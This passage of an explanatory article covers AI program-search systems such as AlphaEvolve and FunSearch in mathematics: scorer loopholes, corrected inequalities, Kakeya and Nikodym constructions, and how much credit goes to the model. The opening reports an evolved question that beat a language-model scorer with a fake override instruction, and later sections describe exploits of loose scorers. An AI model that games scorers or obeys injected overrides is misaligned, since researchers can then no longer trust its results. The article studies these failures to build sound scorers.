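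The puzzle's setter presumably wanted a question that works even if the answer may be a lie. The evolved question instead used a fake override to stop the lying. Ordinary code that applied the puzzle's rules would have ignored the override, but a language model can treat any text it receives as an instruction. A model is therefore a risky part of a scorer even if it usually answers correctly. Nagda and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when the language model judging the code of their evolved graph checkers passed some incorrect ones.

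### A disappointing score that was right

On a problem about polynomials, an unexpected score was correct and the researchers were wrong. Take a polynomial of degree n whose roots add up to zero. Let R2 be the sum of the squares of the roots' distances from zero, and R4 the sum of the fourth powers. Let C4 be the sum of the fourth powers for the critical points. The problem, which goes back to de Bruin and Sharma, is to find all non-negative α and β for which every such polynomial satisfies

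    C4 ≤ α × R4 + β × R2²

Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the complete answer. For degree 5, they believed α had to be at least 0.6 when β was 0, and β at least 0.28 when α was 0. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out pairs of α and β. The score improved as the area covered by the remaining pairs shrank.

The surviving region stayed slightly larger than expected. AlphaEvolve could not push the limits for degree 5 above about 0.5429 and 0.21. The polynomials behind these numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

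| Polynomial | Critical points | C4 | R4 | R2² | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (z − 3)² (z + 2)³ | 3, 1, −2, −2 | 114 | 210 | 900 | if β = 0, α is at least 114/210 ≈ 0.5429 |
| (z − 1)⁴ (z + 4) | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 84 | 260 | 400 | if α = 0, β is at least 84/400 = 0.21 |

The polynomials showed that the researchers had made a mistake in their reasoning, although a score below expectations usually means that the search has missed something. The researchers had derived the figure of 0.6 with the inequality R2² ≤ n × R4, which is an equality only when all roots are equally far from zero. In the key case of real roots, every root would then have to be r or −r for a single number r. Five such numbers can't add up to zero unless r is zero. When the degree is even, half of the roots can be r and half −r, and AlphaEvolve's results for even degrees agreed with the original limit on α.

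The figure of 0.28 came from the inequality R4 ≤ R2², which is an equality only when at most one root is non-zero. Having a single non-zero root also violates the condition that the roots sum to zero, which the researchers had left out of both arguments.

AlphaEvolve's polynomials proved that α and β could not go below the new limits, but left open whether the inequality holds at those limits, because a better search might have found a polynomial that violates it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore stated the corrected inequalities as conjectures.

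The proof came from a method in *An interpolation approach to Schoenberg type inequalities* (Tang, 2025). Tang uses the roots to build a matrix whose eigenvalues (numbers that describe how it stretches space) are the critical points and zero. The sum of the squares of the matrix's stretching factors is fairly easy to bound, and so is the largest factor. A general theorem then gives a bound for every power in between.

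For fourth powers, the bound is C4 ≤ (n − 2)/n × R4. This gives 0.6 for degree 5, the figure Georgiev and colleagues had started from. Tang shows that the bound is the best possible for even degrees, where half the roots can be 1 and half −1. For odd degrees, it could still be improved. In a later version of the work, Tang and Teng Zhang proved both corrected inequalities.

### How the researchers told the cases apart

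In several of these cases, the first sign of an error was a score that violated a proven limit. A score above 0.411 in the overlap problem, or an area below the optimal triangle curve, had to be wrong. This check is unavailable for problems whose answers nobody knows, where it would be most useful.

The size of an improvement is a poor way to tell an exploit from a discovery. Between edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3, the false straight line encloses only about 5 per cent less area than the true curve, which would have looked like an ordinary record. If mathematicians had known only Bollobás's earlier, weaker lower bound, which follows exactly these straight lines, the exploit would have seemed to match it and settle the problem.

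A new theorem can also change how to interpret a surprising score. AlphaEvolve searched for counterexamples to Sendov's conjecture, which says that if all roots of a polynomial lie within distance 1 of zero, each root has a critical point within distance 1 of it. In 2025, a calculated distance of 1.01 could have come from a real counterexample or from a fault in the code that calculated the roots. AlphaEvolve found only the known examples, with a distance of 1. *Beyond Sendov's conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Lech Mazur has since proved the conjecture with the help of a computer, and proves a stronger inequality. A calculated distance of 1.01 would now certainly be due to a fault.

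No theorem could help with the polygon problem, but looking at the points was enough to judge the result. Some vertices were 10^-10 apart, which is plainly not what Erdős had in mind. The sum-product sets took more work because they broke no rule. The researchers had to find out how the program made them before they could judge what would happen at larger sizes.

The de Bruin–Sharma case was convincing because the explanation accounted for a pattern it had not been designed to fit. The requirement that the roots sum to zero implies that the limit on α is wrong for odd degrees and right for even ones, and AlphaEvolve's results matched this pattern. There would be no reason to expect an error in the scorer's arithmetic to depend on whether the degree was odd or even.

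The researchers could also have made the opposite mistake, by assuming that the surprising region was an error and adjusting the scorer until it agreed with that belief. The repair in the triangle problem avoids this risk because it rests on a separate argument about adding and removing edges, which anyone can check without knowing what the final curve should look like.

### What a stricter scorer costs

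Tao says that designing a scorer without loopholes takes considerable human effort. He recommends exact arithmetic, interval arithmetic, and worst-case scores whenever a measurement is uncertain. Each has a drawback. Computing with exact fractions is slower than with rounded decimals, so a program can try fewer constructions in its time limit. Worst-case scores undervalue good constructions. For the three-dimensional sofa, for example, the rigorous count guarantees slightly less than the estimated volume.

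A stricter test can also narrow the search. In a problem about points and lines in the plane, the goal is to place as many points as possible exactly on lines. Rounded arithmetic can't reliably distinguish a point on a line from one extremely close to it, so Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the test exact, but some arrangements don't fit on such a grid, so AlphaEvolve could no longer find them.

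A strict scorer may also give the search less to work with. On a problem about packing squares into a larger square, any overlap, however small, scored minus infinity, so the score didn't show whether an invalid arrangement was getting closer to a valid one. For the hexagons and cubes, the team had used a penalty that grew with the overlap. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results for several numbers of squares up to 50 but missed them for some larger numbers. The harsh penalty may have contributed, though the team did not test a milder one on this problem.

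A score can sometimes be both strict and informative. Erdős asked for the largest set of whole numbers from 1 to N in which multiplying any two members (or a member by itself) and adding 1 gives a multiple of a perfect square greater than 1. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, in steps of 25, satisfy this rule because the result is always divisible by 25. A suitable score is the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that the set contains, minus 1 for every pair that breaks the rule. The fraction is never more than 1, so a single violation brings the score to zero or below. Every positive score therefore belongs to a valid set, while invalid sets still score higher as their violations decrease. AlphaEvolve quickly found the set in steps of 25 and nothing better, and a later proof showed that no set does better once N is large enough.

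Tao found that AlphaEvolve could choose its own level of detail for integrals, such as the number of points in a grid, as long as the score accounted for the largest error the chosen grid could cause. Otherwise, a program could gain by choosing a coarse grid whose error happened to raise its score.

Many projects compromise by using a fast scorer during the search and a strict one at the end, as the team did for flat polynomials. The strict scorer keeps an exploit from becoming a published result, but it can't stop one from taking over the population during the search. If that happens, a run of several days can end with programs that all fail the strict scorer, and the researchers have to repair the fast scorer and start again.

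## What have mathematicians proved from the programs' output?

A program that gives good constructions for 20 primes may fail at the next one. To turn its output into a theorem, mathematicians must prove that the construction is valid for every prime, and usually also find a formula for its size. AlphaEvolve's work on Kakeya sets is the clearest example because its three-dimensional construction is short enough to check by hand.

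### A Kakeya set that works for infinitely many primes

In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a point in d dimensions is a list of d numbers from 0 to p − 1. A line consists of the p points reached from a starting point by adding multiples of a fixed non-zero vector, which gives the line's direction. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make the set as small as possible.

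For p = 3 and d = 2, there are nine points and four directions. One Kakeya set is the union of these lines:

| Direction | Points on the line |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 00, 10, 20 |
| (0, 1) | 00, 01, 02 |
| (1, 1) | 01, 12, 20 |
| (1, 2) | 00, 12, 21 |

The lines overlap so much that their union has only seven points, the smallest possible number. In three dimensions, the smallest Kakeya sets contain about a quarter of all points when p is large.

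Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. One of the resulting constructions works in three dimensions for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The set contains

1. every point (x, y, z) for which y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g are both in S,
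2. every point (0, y, z) for which y + z² is in S,
3. every point (0, y, 0).

School algebra is enough to prove that this is a Kakeya set. Along a line in direction (1, a, b), the first expression in part 1 equals x² + (a + b)x plus a constant, and the second equals x² + (a − b)x plus another constant. With a suitable starting point, they become (x + (a + b)/2)² and (x + (a − b)/2)². Both are squares for every x, so the set contains the whole line. Part 2 covers the directions (0, a, 1) in the same way, part 3 covers (0, 1, 0), and there are no other directions.

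Finding the size is harder. S has (p + 1)/2 members, and each pair of them gives one point of part 1 for every x, so each non-zero x contributes ((p + 1)/2)² points. At x = 0 the three parts overlap, and the overlap has to be counted for all p at once. The total is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8. For p = 5, there are 36 points with x non-zero and 17 with x = 0, for a total of 53 out of 125.

### From a pattern to a formal proof

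The researchers gave constructions like this to Deep Think, the reasoning system they also used on the sum-product problem, and asked it to find a formula for the size. When it produced a formula and a proof, they compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. A match made them more confident, though a correct formula can still have a faulty proof.

In one case the mathematicians wanted to be certain, so they used a third Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. The computer checks every step, so a reader need not trust either Deep Think or AlphaProof. The translation succeeded because the argument, though long, was elementary, and Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained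 everything it relied on.

This process did not work in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof connected the size of AlphaEvolve's set to elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1. Modulo p, such a curve has roughly p points, but the number varies irregularly from one prime to the next. Georgiev and colleagues therefore had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

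| Dimensions | Size of AlphaEvolve's set | Already known | How the researchers checked the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 | first two terms | computed sizes, then Lean |
| 4 | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, with an error of order p^(3/2) | first two terms | by hand |
| 5 | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256, with an error of order p^(5/2) | first two terms | by hand |

The improvements are very small. In three dimensions, the new set has about p³/4 points, at most on the order of p fewer than the earlier construction. For p = 101, it has 266,501 points, and by an older theorem every such Kakeya set has at least 260,145. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was the published one in different coordinates, except inside a three-dimensional slice. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, which did not focus on the smaller terms.

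### Nikodym sets

In a Nikodym set, by contrast, every point in the space, whether or not it is in the set, must lie on some line whose other points are all in the set. For p = 3 in two dimensions, the five points 00, 10, 20, 01 and 02 are enough. The point 11, for example, is on a line with 20 and 02. Four points are too few, because they form only six pairs, each pair is on a line with only one other point, and the space has nine points.

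Mathematicians expect that, for large p, a Nikodym set must contain nearly the whole space, so they ask how many points can be removed. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve removed the eight surfaces z = xⁱy, where i is a nonzero integer from −4 to 4. Each surface has about p² points, and the computed cases suggested that removing them leaves a Nikodym set of about p³ − 8p² points.

Deep Think's attempt to prove this produced an argument, labelled heuristic in its output, that one could remove many more surfaces, about 2p² log p points in total (natural logarithm). *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) reports that the researchers, on reading this argument, saw that they could prove the same bound by removing points at random instead of surfaces.

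Suppose each point is removed with a probability slightly below 2 log p / p. A line through a given point has p − 1 other points, and the chance that none of them is removed is slightly more than 1/p². About p² lines pass through each point, so a typical point still has many intact lines. The chance that even one point in the space has none becomes tiny as p grows. So a suitable set exists for every large p, although the proof doesn't construct one.

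The surfaces turned out to be useful after all. A line meets a surface of degree D where a certain polynomial of degree D is zero, so it misses the surface if the polynomial has no zeros. The chance of this is roughly the chance that a random shuffle of D cards leaves no card in its original place. The higher this chance, the more surfaces one can remove before some point has no intact lines left.

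| Degree of the surfaces | Chance that a line misses one | Number of surfaces one could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.89 log p |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.82 log p |
| 4 | 3/8 | 2.04 log p |
| very high | 0.368 | 2 log p |

Most of AlphaEvolve's surfaces had a degree above 2, but the table suggests using only surfaces of degree 2. Deep Think could not make this work, but it identified the obstacle. If a point lies on a removed surface, almost every line through it meets the surface a second time, because a quadratic equation with one solution usually has another. The point therefore loses nearly all its lines.

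Tao overcame the obstacle by putting back a few randomly chosen points. He also allowed a small number of points to fail and repaired each failure by adding most of a line. These changes did not come from any AI system, and they made the gain smaller than expected.

| Construction in three dimensions | Points removed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces | 8p² | suggested by computed cases |
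| Deep Think's larger family of surfaces | 2p² log p | heuristic |
| Random points | 2p² log p | proved |
| Random surfaces of degree 2 | 2.89p² log p | conjecture |
| Random surfaces of degree 2, with repairs | 2.44p² log p | proved by Tao |

For p = 1,009, ignoring smaller terms, Tao's set leaves out about 17p² points, or 1.7 per cent of the space. His theorem covers every dimension from three up and shows that purely random removal is not the best method. Tao wrote the proof himself but calls the computer explorations instrumental in finding it. The only part of AlphaEvolve's construction that Tao kept is the idea of removing surfaces of low degree.

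In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a good Nikodym set after the researchers told it what size was possible, and Deep Think verified it. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer then pointed out that the set was a special case of a known construction. The scorer could not have revealed this because it measured only the set's size.

### Bell curves and sums of two numbers

AlphaEvolve's data also led to a theorem about the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which asks how many values a − b can take when a, b, a + b and a + 2b each take at most N values. After AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the exponent from 1.61226 to 1.668, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a program that would handle hundreds of similar problems at once, hoping to see a general pattern.

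One family of these problems restricts only a, b and a + b, and asks how many values a + sb can take for a given fraction s. The answer is at most N², since there are at most N choices for a and N for b, so the exponent is never more than 2. AlphaEvolve's lower bounds rose towards 2 as the fraction became more complicated. For s = m/n in lowest terms, they roughly followed the formula

    2 − 0.16 / log(|m| + |n|)

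This gives about 1.93 when |m| + |n| is 10 and about 1.97 when it is 100.

These numbers alone were weak evidence because they were only lower bounds, and a slowly changing logarithm had already produced a false improvement in the sum-product problem. But AlphaEvolve had also output the probability distributions of a and b behind each bound, and these looked like bell curves. Tao (2025) used this shape in *Sum-difference exponents for boundedly many slopes, and rational complexity* to prove that the exponent approaches 2 at least this fast, up to a constant factor.

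Tao also proved that the exponent can't approach 2 any faster, which no construction could have shown. He guessed this matching upper bound once he had the lower bound, and proved it with known inequalities about entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The bell curves were good but not quite optimal, so a proof that assumed they were the best distributions would have failed.

### A structure nobody had asked for

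Mathematicians searching for high scores can also find something the score doesn't measure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a case involving permutations, the possible orders of a deck of cards. A series of allowed swaps can turn some orders into others, and all the orders that lie between two given ones form a Bruhat interval. Five mathematicians, including Jordan Ellenberg, wanted intervals with a large d-invariant, which measures an interval's complexity.

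AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group studied the intervals in those cases, found that they formed high-dimensional cubes, and published the result as a preprint in January 2026. People made this discovery by reading the code, as they did with the symmetry in FunSearch's admissible sets.

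### Worst cases for known algorithms

FunSearch has also helped people prove how badly some standard algorithms can perform. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, used it to write programs that output difficult inputs for these algorithms. They usually scored an input by the ratio between the algorithm's result and the best possible one. They then simplified the best programs by hand and looked for a general pattern they could prove.

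One search looked for lists of items that make best fit perform badly. Best fit is the bin-packing rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. In this version of the problem, an opponent chooses the item sizes, but the items arrive in random order. In the strongest earlier example, best fit used on average 1.3 times as many bins as necessary. For bins of size 1, FunSearch found a list with seven items of size 0.114, five of size 0.08, one of size 0.2 and one of size 0.6. Over 10,000 random orders of this list, best fit used on average about 1.498 times as many bins as necessary.

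The researchers saw that most of the list consisted of two groups, each made up of identical items. They kept only this feature and chose m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m, for bins of size m(m + 1). With m = 6, the bins hold 42 units, and there are six items of size 7 and seven of size 6. Putting each kind in its own bin fills two bins exactly. A bin that contains both kinds can't be exactly full, because 7i + 6j = 42 has no solution in positive integers, so mixing the two kinds requires a third bin. As m grows, best fit becomes almost certain to mix them, so the ratio approaches 3/2.

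The final score rose by only about 0.002, but a theorem with a proof of a few lines had replaced the average over 10,000 trials. Local search on the sizes had reached 1.478, already well above 1.3, but its best list had 13 different sizes and no visible pattern to generalize.

A second target was the Nemhauser-Ullmann algorithm for the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a profit. The algorithm adds items one at a time. After each addition, it keeps a list of the selections that no other selection beats on both weight and profit. If the earlier lists were never much longer than the final one, the algorithm would be efficient whenever the final list was short. In the worst previously known example, an earlier list was about twice as long as the final one. FunSearch found an example in which an earlier list was 647 times as long as the final one.

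The simplified example shows how this can happen. It starts with many good items of weight 8 and profit 8, and many poor items of weight 2 and profit 1. The poor items fill gaps between multiples of 8, so a huge number of selections are worth keeping. Two more good items, of weights 4 and 2, then fill the same gaps better and make most of those selections obsolete. Nikoleit and colleagues replaced the equal weights with powers of 2 to prove that the ratio can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of items.

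| Problem | Earlier worst case | Local search | FunSearch | After human work | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, random order | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Knapsack lists | 2 | 1.93 | 646.92 | grows faster than any power | exponential |
| Hierarchical k-median clustering | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 | 16 |
| Gasoline problem | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 | none known |

Each local search lasted three minutes, so the table shows little about how well a longer search would do. The method also failed on some problems, including a variant of the k-means clustering problem.

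The clustering problem is to determine how much worse groups become if each coarser grouping has to come from merging groups in a finer one. The researchers proved that the loss can be as large as the golden ratio, about 1.618. The gasoline problem is to place fuel canisters around a circular route so that a car needs the smallest possible tank. One computed example refuted a conjecture that a certain algorithm never needs more than twice the best tank size. Larger examples suggest ratios approaching 4, 6 and 8 in two, three and four dimensions, but the researchers have not been able to prove that the trend continues.

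### What scored search adds to automated proof

In all these problems, the program search could improve only one bound, either the upper or the lower. More searching may produce a smaller Kakeya set, but it can't prove that none exists below a certain size.

Language models can now help to prove such general statements. According to Quanta Magazine, Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT in 2025 to prove that an optimization method published by Yurii Nesterov in 1983 always converges. Testing the method on any number of functions could not have proved this. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs, but they contained useful steps, which he checked and fed back. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They were responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of which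 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Lean removes doubts about the steps of a proof, but people still have to compare the formal statement with the intended problem. In about 38 cases, the Lean code released with a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xena also uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a statement can go wrong. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless version in Lean allows zero, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of that version, but it would accept a correct proof of a true statement that was easier than the intended one.

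Scored search still has a role in finding something to prove. AlphaEvolve's output gave Tao the idea of removing surfaces to make a Nikodym set, and led Ellenberg's group to large cubes they had not expected to find. A general model could provide such leads too, and it can write and run its own search programs. But when the answer is an unknown object that is easy to score, a search can test millions of candidates before anyone has a conjecture to prove.

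## How much is owed to the language model, and how much to the people who set up the search?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how much individual parts of FunSearch contribute by removing them and running the search again on the symmetric (15, 10) admissible set, which has 3,003 recipes for building cap sets. They ran the complete system and four reduced versions five times each, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

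| Version | Difference from FunSearch | Runs that found all 3,003 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | none | 2 of 5 |
| One example | each prompt shows one earlier program, not two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | all programs share one population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | every prompt shows only the starting program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | the program must output the whole ordered list of candidates | 0 of 5 |

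With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one could be due to chance, but the complete system also found larger sets on average than any reduced version. The skeleton and the evolutionary search, which are both separate from the language model, mattered most.

### FunSearch with other program writers

The same team then replaced Codey with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and kept the rest of FunSearch. None of the five runs with StarCoder found all 3,003 recipes, but the sets it found were still large enough to beat Tyrrell's earlier bound on the growth rate of cap sets.

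The researchers also tried random edits, as in classical genetic programming. Their code inserted, deleted and changed operations from a list they had written by hand. They tuned the code so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 recipes short of the full set.

That is clearly worse than Codey, but random edits probably still found enough recipes to beat Tyrrell's record of 2.2180. By the formula given earlier, the starting program's 1,842 recipes prove a bound of 2.2172, a set of 2,763 would prove 2.2191, and the full set proves 2.2195. The symmetric skeleton therefore nearly matched the old record before any search began. But people got the idea for that skeleton from reading a program that Codey had written, so the credit is hard to divide.

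A third comparison used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions at once. The team split each problem into 1,024 cases and ran the solver on each case for at least 50 hours.

| Method | Largest full-size set found |
|---|---|
| SAT solver | (9, 5) |
| FunSearch | (12, 7) |
| SAT solver with Tyrrell's handmade constraints | (11, 7) |
| FunSearch with the symmetry | (15, 10) |

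The first two rows are a fair comparison. The last two are less fair because the solver used Tyrrell's constraints but not the symmetry, which might have helped it too.

### Cheap and expensive models

According to Google DeepMind's comparison of the two systems, FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, while AlphaEvolve benefits from the best ones. This makes sense if a model's knowledge can help only when the prompt explains the problem, because FunSearch's prompts contain so little information about it.

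Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one on the first autocorrelation inequality, using 50 runs of the cheap model and 20 of the expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result, but the expensive one cost roughly 15 times as much per unit of input text and 30 times as much per unit of output. If the calls were about equally long, the cheap model cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much overall. The most economical way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars in total for model calls.

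The researchers call this problem simple, and the result did not hold for Nikodym sets, where the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. They also saw runs with only expensive models do worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. They attribute this to the variety a weaker model adds, even though its ideas are worse on average.

Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the record much sooner than runs with two, but they cost more because they made more model calls in total.

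### What hints did

On several problems, a hint from the researchers made more difference than the choice of model did in the autocorrelation test.

| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikodym sets in two dimensions | leaves out about q log q points | the size that is possible | leaves out about q^(3/2) points |
| Difference bases | no improvement on 2.6571 | code for Singer difference sets | 2.6390 |
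| Erdős discrepancy problem | about 200 terms | try multiplicative sequences | 380 terms |

The Nikodym hint is the strangest because it contained no method. The space has q² points, where q is the square of a prime. For q = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000. AlphaEvolve was told only that it was possible to leave out the larger number of points. It immediately began leaving out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and later reached the full amount. Perhaps the exponent pointed the model towards structures that exist only when q is a perfect square.

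For difference bases, people supplied the central mathematical idea, which was to use Singer difference sets. A Singer difference set is a set of remainders in which every non-zero remainder occurs exactly once as a difference. For example, the differences of {0, 1, 3} modulo 7 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. AlphaEvolve turned such sets into a better difference basis than anyone had published.

In a multiplicative sequence, the term in position 6, for example, is the product of the terms in positions 2 and 3. Advice about multiplicative sequences nearly doubled AlphaEvolve's score on the discrepancy problem but left it far behind an older method. *A SAT Attack on the Erdos Discrepancy Conjecture* (2014) used a SAT solver, which doesn't need a score that improves in small steps, to find a sequence of 1,160 terms and prove that none is longer.

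AlphaEvolve needed no expert guidance on the Kakeya needle problem with a fixed number of triangles, where it beat a published construction by Keich within five to ten rounds of evolution. It needed much more help to write one program for any number of triangles. Its first programs fell short of Keich's construction when there were many triangles, and so did those it wrote after a hint to avoid that approach. The researchers then suggested starting from Keich's construction, which requires the number of triangles to be a power of two. AlphaEvolve extended it to other numbers, but the covered area jumped just after each power of two, and AlphaEvolve needed another prompt to reduce the jumps.

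Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. It tends to refine the advice it is given without changing the basic idea, so bad advice makes the results worse. Withholding information could also help, since programs generalized better when the prompt showed the best known solutions only for small sizes. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to improve the results, and that nobody on the team knew why.

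### Does the evolution matter?

If the results depend mostly on the model and the hints, a much simpler search might do as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first baseline, independent sampling, sends Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, works in rounds of 20 programs. Each new prompt includes three programs from the previous round, picked at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

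The study compared independent and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, using models from the same family, the same prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a difference on any single problem could be due to chance.

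| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty principle | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points in a triangle | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
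| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling equals or beats AlphaEvolve's May 2025 results in the first four rows and falls short in the other five. The first four problems have between 3 and 78 unknown numbers. The others have no such limit. For example, an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions has 6,523 coordinates. The simple methods therefore do well on small problems, where a standard optimizer inside a single program may be enough. It's unclear whether AlphaEvolve's lead on the larger problems comes from its evolutionary search, because it probably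 also had a bigger budget and more expert advice.

Independent sampling did much better here than in the FunSearch experiment without evolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than Codey, its prompt stated the problem, and each program could run its own numerical search for up to five minutes.

The study concludes that the choice of search space matters more than the search method. For the uncertainty principle, all four methods in the table used functions built from four polynomials. The researchers themselves, rather than a search system, then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

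Prompts can distort comparisons between search methods. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles advises where to place large and small circles and which optimizer to use. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. The expert prompt made both baselines worse, and the result from sequential sampling fell from 2.63590 to 2.621. The advice probably addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

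### Where the calls go

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* records 121 runs of four open systems, each lasting 100 rounds. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. This share grew during 118 of the runs. On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically only six generations from the starting program, so most of the model calls went into branches that did not produce it.

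The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, such as step sizes or the number of repetitions, and this doesn't require a language model. The researchers took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust their settings, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, the tuned program scored 0.886 on a Heilbronn problem, compared with the run's best of 0.521.

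The later part of a run may therefore be mostly compute-heavy tuning. The earlier part may still have been necessary, because the tuned programs contained structure that evolution had already produced. AlphaEvolve's runs are also much longer than 100 rounds, which leaves more time for structural changes.

The researchers also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. So a good prompt, containing the right earlier programs, explains much of a breakthrough, and luck explains some of the rest.

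### Standard optimizers

Another test is to give the same problem to software without a language model. In *Is AlphaEvolve problem B.1 hard?*, Damek Davis did this with the first autocorrelation inequality to get a sense of whether the problems AlphaEvolve had solved were hard. The lack of success mentioned earlier suggests that this one was. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the best functions are too irregular for standard methods, and they see the result as evidence of how much effort AlphaEvolve can save.

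Boyer and Li at first beat AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality. Besides gradient methods, they used simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck.

Commercial software was enough for two of the small geometry problems. The Berlin research institute ZIB reports that a team using the solver FICO Xpress beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing and distance ratios within weeks of the announcement. FICO, which sells the solver, reports a total radius of 2.63591551 for 26 circles, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586275. It says the team only had to write down the problem in its most natural form. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls AlphaEvolve "not suitable" for the kinds of problem that solvers like Xpress usually handle, including nonlinear ones with continuous variables.

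People can also improve what AlphaEvolve produces. *ImprovEvolve* uses it to write two functions, one that improves a solution and one that disturbs it, and then applies them in turn. The evolved program set records for packing 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. After people lightly edited it, it also set records for 14, 17 and 23.

### Had the models read the answers?

A language model's training data may have contained a solution, or most of one. This may be why AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya set was so close to a published one, but the model could also have arrived at it independently, and we can't tell which from the program alone. A new record is safer evidence that the model didn't just recall the solution, because nobody had published that exact construction, although the method behind it may still have been in the training data.

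The baseline study used models whose training data ended in January 2025, four months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's records, so the models could not have learned the records from that data. Newer models can't necessarily reproduce the records, even though their training data could have included them. In the same study, OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2 and a smaller model reached only 348 on the kissing problem.

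The prompt can also reveal answers. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt gives AlphaEvolve's published value, 2.635, as the best known total. The Nikodym experiment suggests that even a number like this can be a powerful hint.

### Three months with eleven mathematicians

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Google DeepMind researchers describe how 11 outside mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on problems they chose themselves. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, an average of over 200 each. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One participant did many short runs, changing the set-up after each, before starting any that lasted several days.

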